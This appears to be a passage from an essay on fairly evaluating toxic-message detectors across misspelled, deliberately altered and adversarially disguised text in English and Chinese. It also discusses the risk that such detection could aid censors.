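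Wrongly flagging genuine messages could also silence people who already hesitate to write. Reynolds and Wu interviewed 11 Facebook users with dyslexia, and ten found writing there harder than reading. Several posted or commented less because they feared making mistakes in public. One asked relatives to remove comments that corrected her spelling. This is a good reason for a platform to ask users about doubtful words in private.

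These studies cover English, French and Italian, but not Chinese. A Chinese writer with dyslexia who types in pinyin may have more trouble picking the right character from the list, and so produce the same wrong homophones that evaders use. Measuring this would require messages from such writers.

### A test with harmless text in every class

A test of the whole system needs harmful and harmless messages with each kind of spelling. The table gives an English example of each.

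| Spelling | Harmful message | Harmless message |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | you are an idiot | see you at the station |
| Ordinary error | you are an idipt | see you at the staton |
| Deliberate harmless spelling | you are sooooo stupid | sooooo happy for you |
| Adversarial edit | you are an id1ot | our suic1de helpline opens at nine |

The Chinese part needs the same eight classes. 房间很赶紧, a mistyped version of "The room is clean", is a harmless ordinary error. A harmless adversarial edit could be 妈妈，加我薇信 ("Mum, add me on WeChat") on a platform that blocks the usual spelling.

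Altering only one class of documents can make a detector look more accurate than it is. Shill and Nandi tested the detection of AI-written text by applying the same changes to human and AI-written documents. One detector's AUROC rose from 0.752 to 0.996 when only the AI text contained invisible characters, but fell to 0.576 when both did. The detector had reacted to the characters themselves. At a threshold that flagged 1% of unaltered human documents, the detector flagged 98% of the altered ones.

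They set the threshold on half of the unaltered human documents so that the detector flagged 1% of them, then kept it fixed for every test on the other half. A spelling test should do the same with harmless messages in standard spelling, then report how many harmless messages the detector flags in each of the other classes. Choosing a new threshold for each class would hide the increase in false positives.

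An evaluation should report false positives by message length, because moderation systems handle many short messages. At the same 1% threshold, one detector in Shill and Nandi's study flagged 61% of human-written texts cut to 50 words.

To label intent reliably, researchers have to know how each spelling arose. They could record keystrokes as people type ordinary messages and keep the errors left in the final text. For adversarial edits, they could ask other writers to get specific messages past a filter. Aggarwal and Zesch asked their annotators to imagine doing this. Such edits may differ from the ones real evaders make, so the test should also include altered messages from platforms, with any unclear cases labelled as uncertain. If the same string, such as "idi0t", occurs both as a slip and as a deliberate edit, researchers should report those cases separately.

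The results should also be reported separately for each language and for four groups of writers, namely first-language writers, second-language writers, dialect speakers and writers with dyslexia. With eight classes, two languages and four groups, the test has 64 parts. If a part has 1,000 harmless messages, a detector with a true false-positive rate of 1% would usually flag between 0.4% and 1.6% of them. If it has only 100, a detector that flagged none could still have a true rate of 3%. Putting 1,000 harmless messages in every part would require 64,000 messages in total.

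Some sources and attack methods should appear only in the final test. David and colleagues' detector of malicious requests had an AUROC of 0.998 on new examples from the datasets it was trained on. When they held out a whole dataset from training and tested on it, five versions of the detector scored between 0.81 and 0.92, even with no typos added.

Minor details of scoring can also distort the results. Ye and colleagues note that the correct answers in NoisyHate are all in lower case, so a program that changes "Stupiid" to "Stupid" may get no credit for a correct repair. A test of spelling correction should ignore differences in capitalization.

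No public dataset appears to combine all these classes in English and Chinese. *Toxicity Detection towards Adaptability to Changing Perturbations* (2024) describes the main toxicity detection datasets, including ToxiCN for Chinese and NoisyHate for altered English text. The test sets by Yang and colleagues and Feng and colleagues cover several kinds of altered Chinese but no English, and neither separates known accidents from deliberate edits. Combining existing sets would fill some of the 64 parts but leave out most of the harmless misspellings needed to test whether a detector is fair.

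### The censorship objection

People also disguise words to get past censors. Aggarwal and Zesch warn that better detection could help authoritarian governments suppress opinions that aren't hateful, because citizens could no longer avoid censorship by changing their spelling. The danger is greatest for methods that restore disguised words. C2TU searches for the words on its list, so a censor could replace the insults with the names of dissidents.

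One reply is that judging messages by their content protects people who disguise harmless ones. A platform that follows this design would publish the notice about the "suic1de" helpline, while one that punished disguised spelling would delete it. The design could also avoid some mistakes of crude filters. Aggarwal and Zesch mention Richard Gaywood, who could not use his surname on a platform because it contains "gay". A system that considers that a word might be a name would be less likely to block him. But this only helps if the platform's rules are reasonable, because a government that bans criticism could use the same accuracy to censor more effectively.

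Another reply is that filters also protect speech. Aggarwal and Zesch argue that people from marginalised groups might dare to speak again if they faced fewer threats. This benefit is real, but it goes to users of well-run platforms and doesn't compensate people who live under censorship.

A more persuasive argument is that censors don't need this research to read disguised text. General language models can already recover many altered words, and a government can hire people to collect new ones. Refusing to study the problem would therefore slow censors only a little, while moderators would keep making avoidable mistakes. Researchers can still limit how much they help censors. There is a good case for publishing the test described above, because it consists largely of harmless messages and mainly helps people find out whom a detector wrongly flags. Up-to-date lists of the disguises people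 use to avoid political censorship would help a censor much more, so researchers should keep them private.
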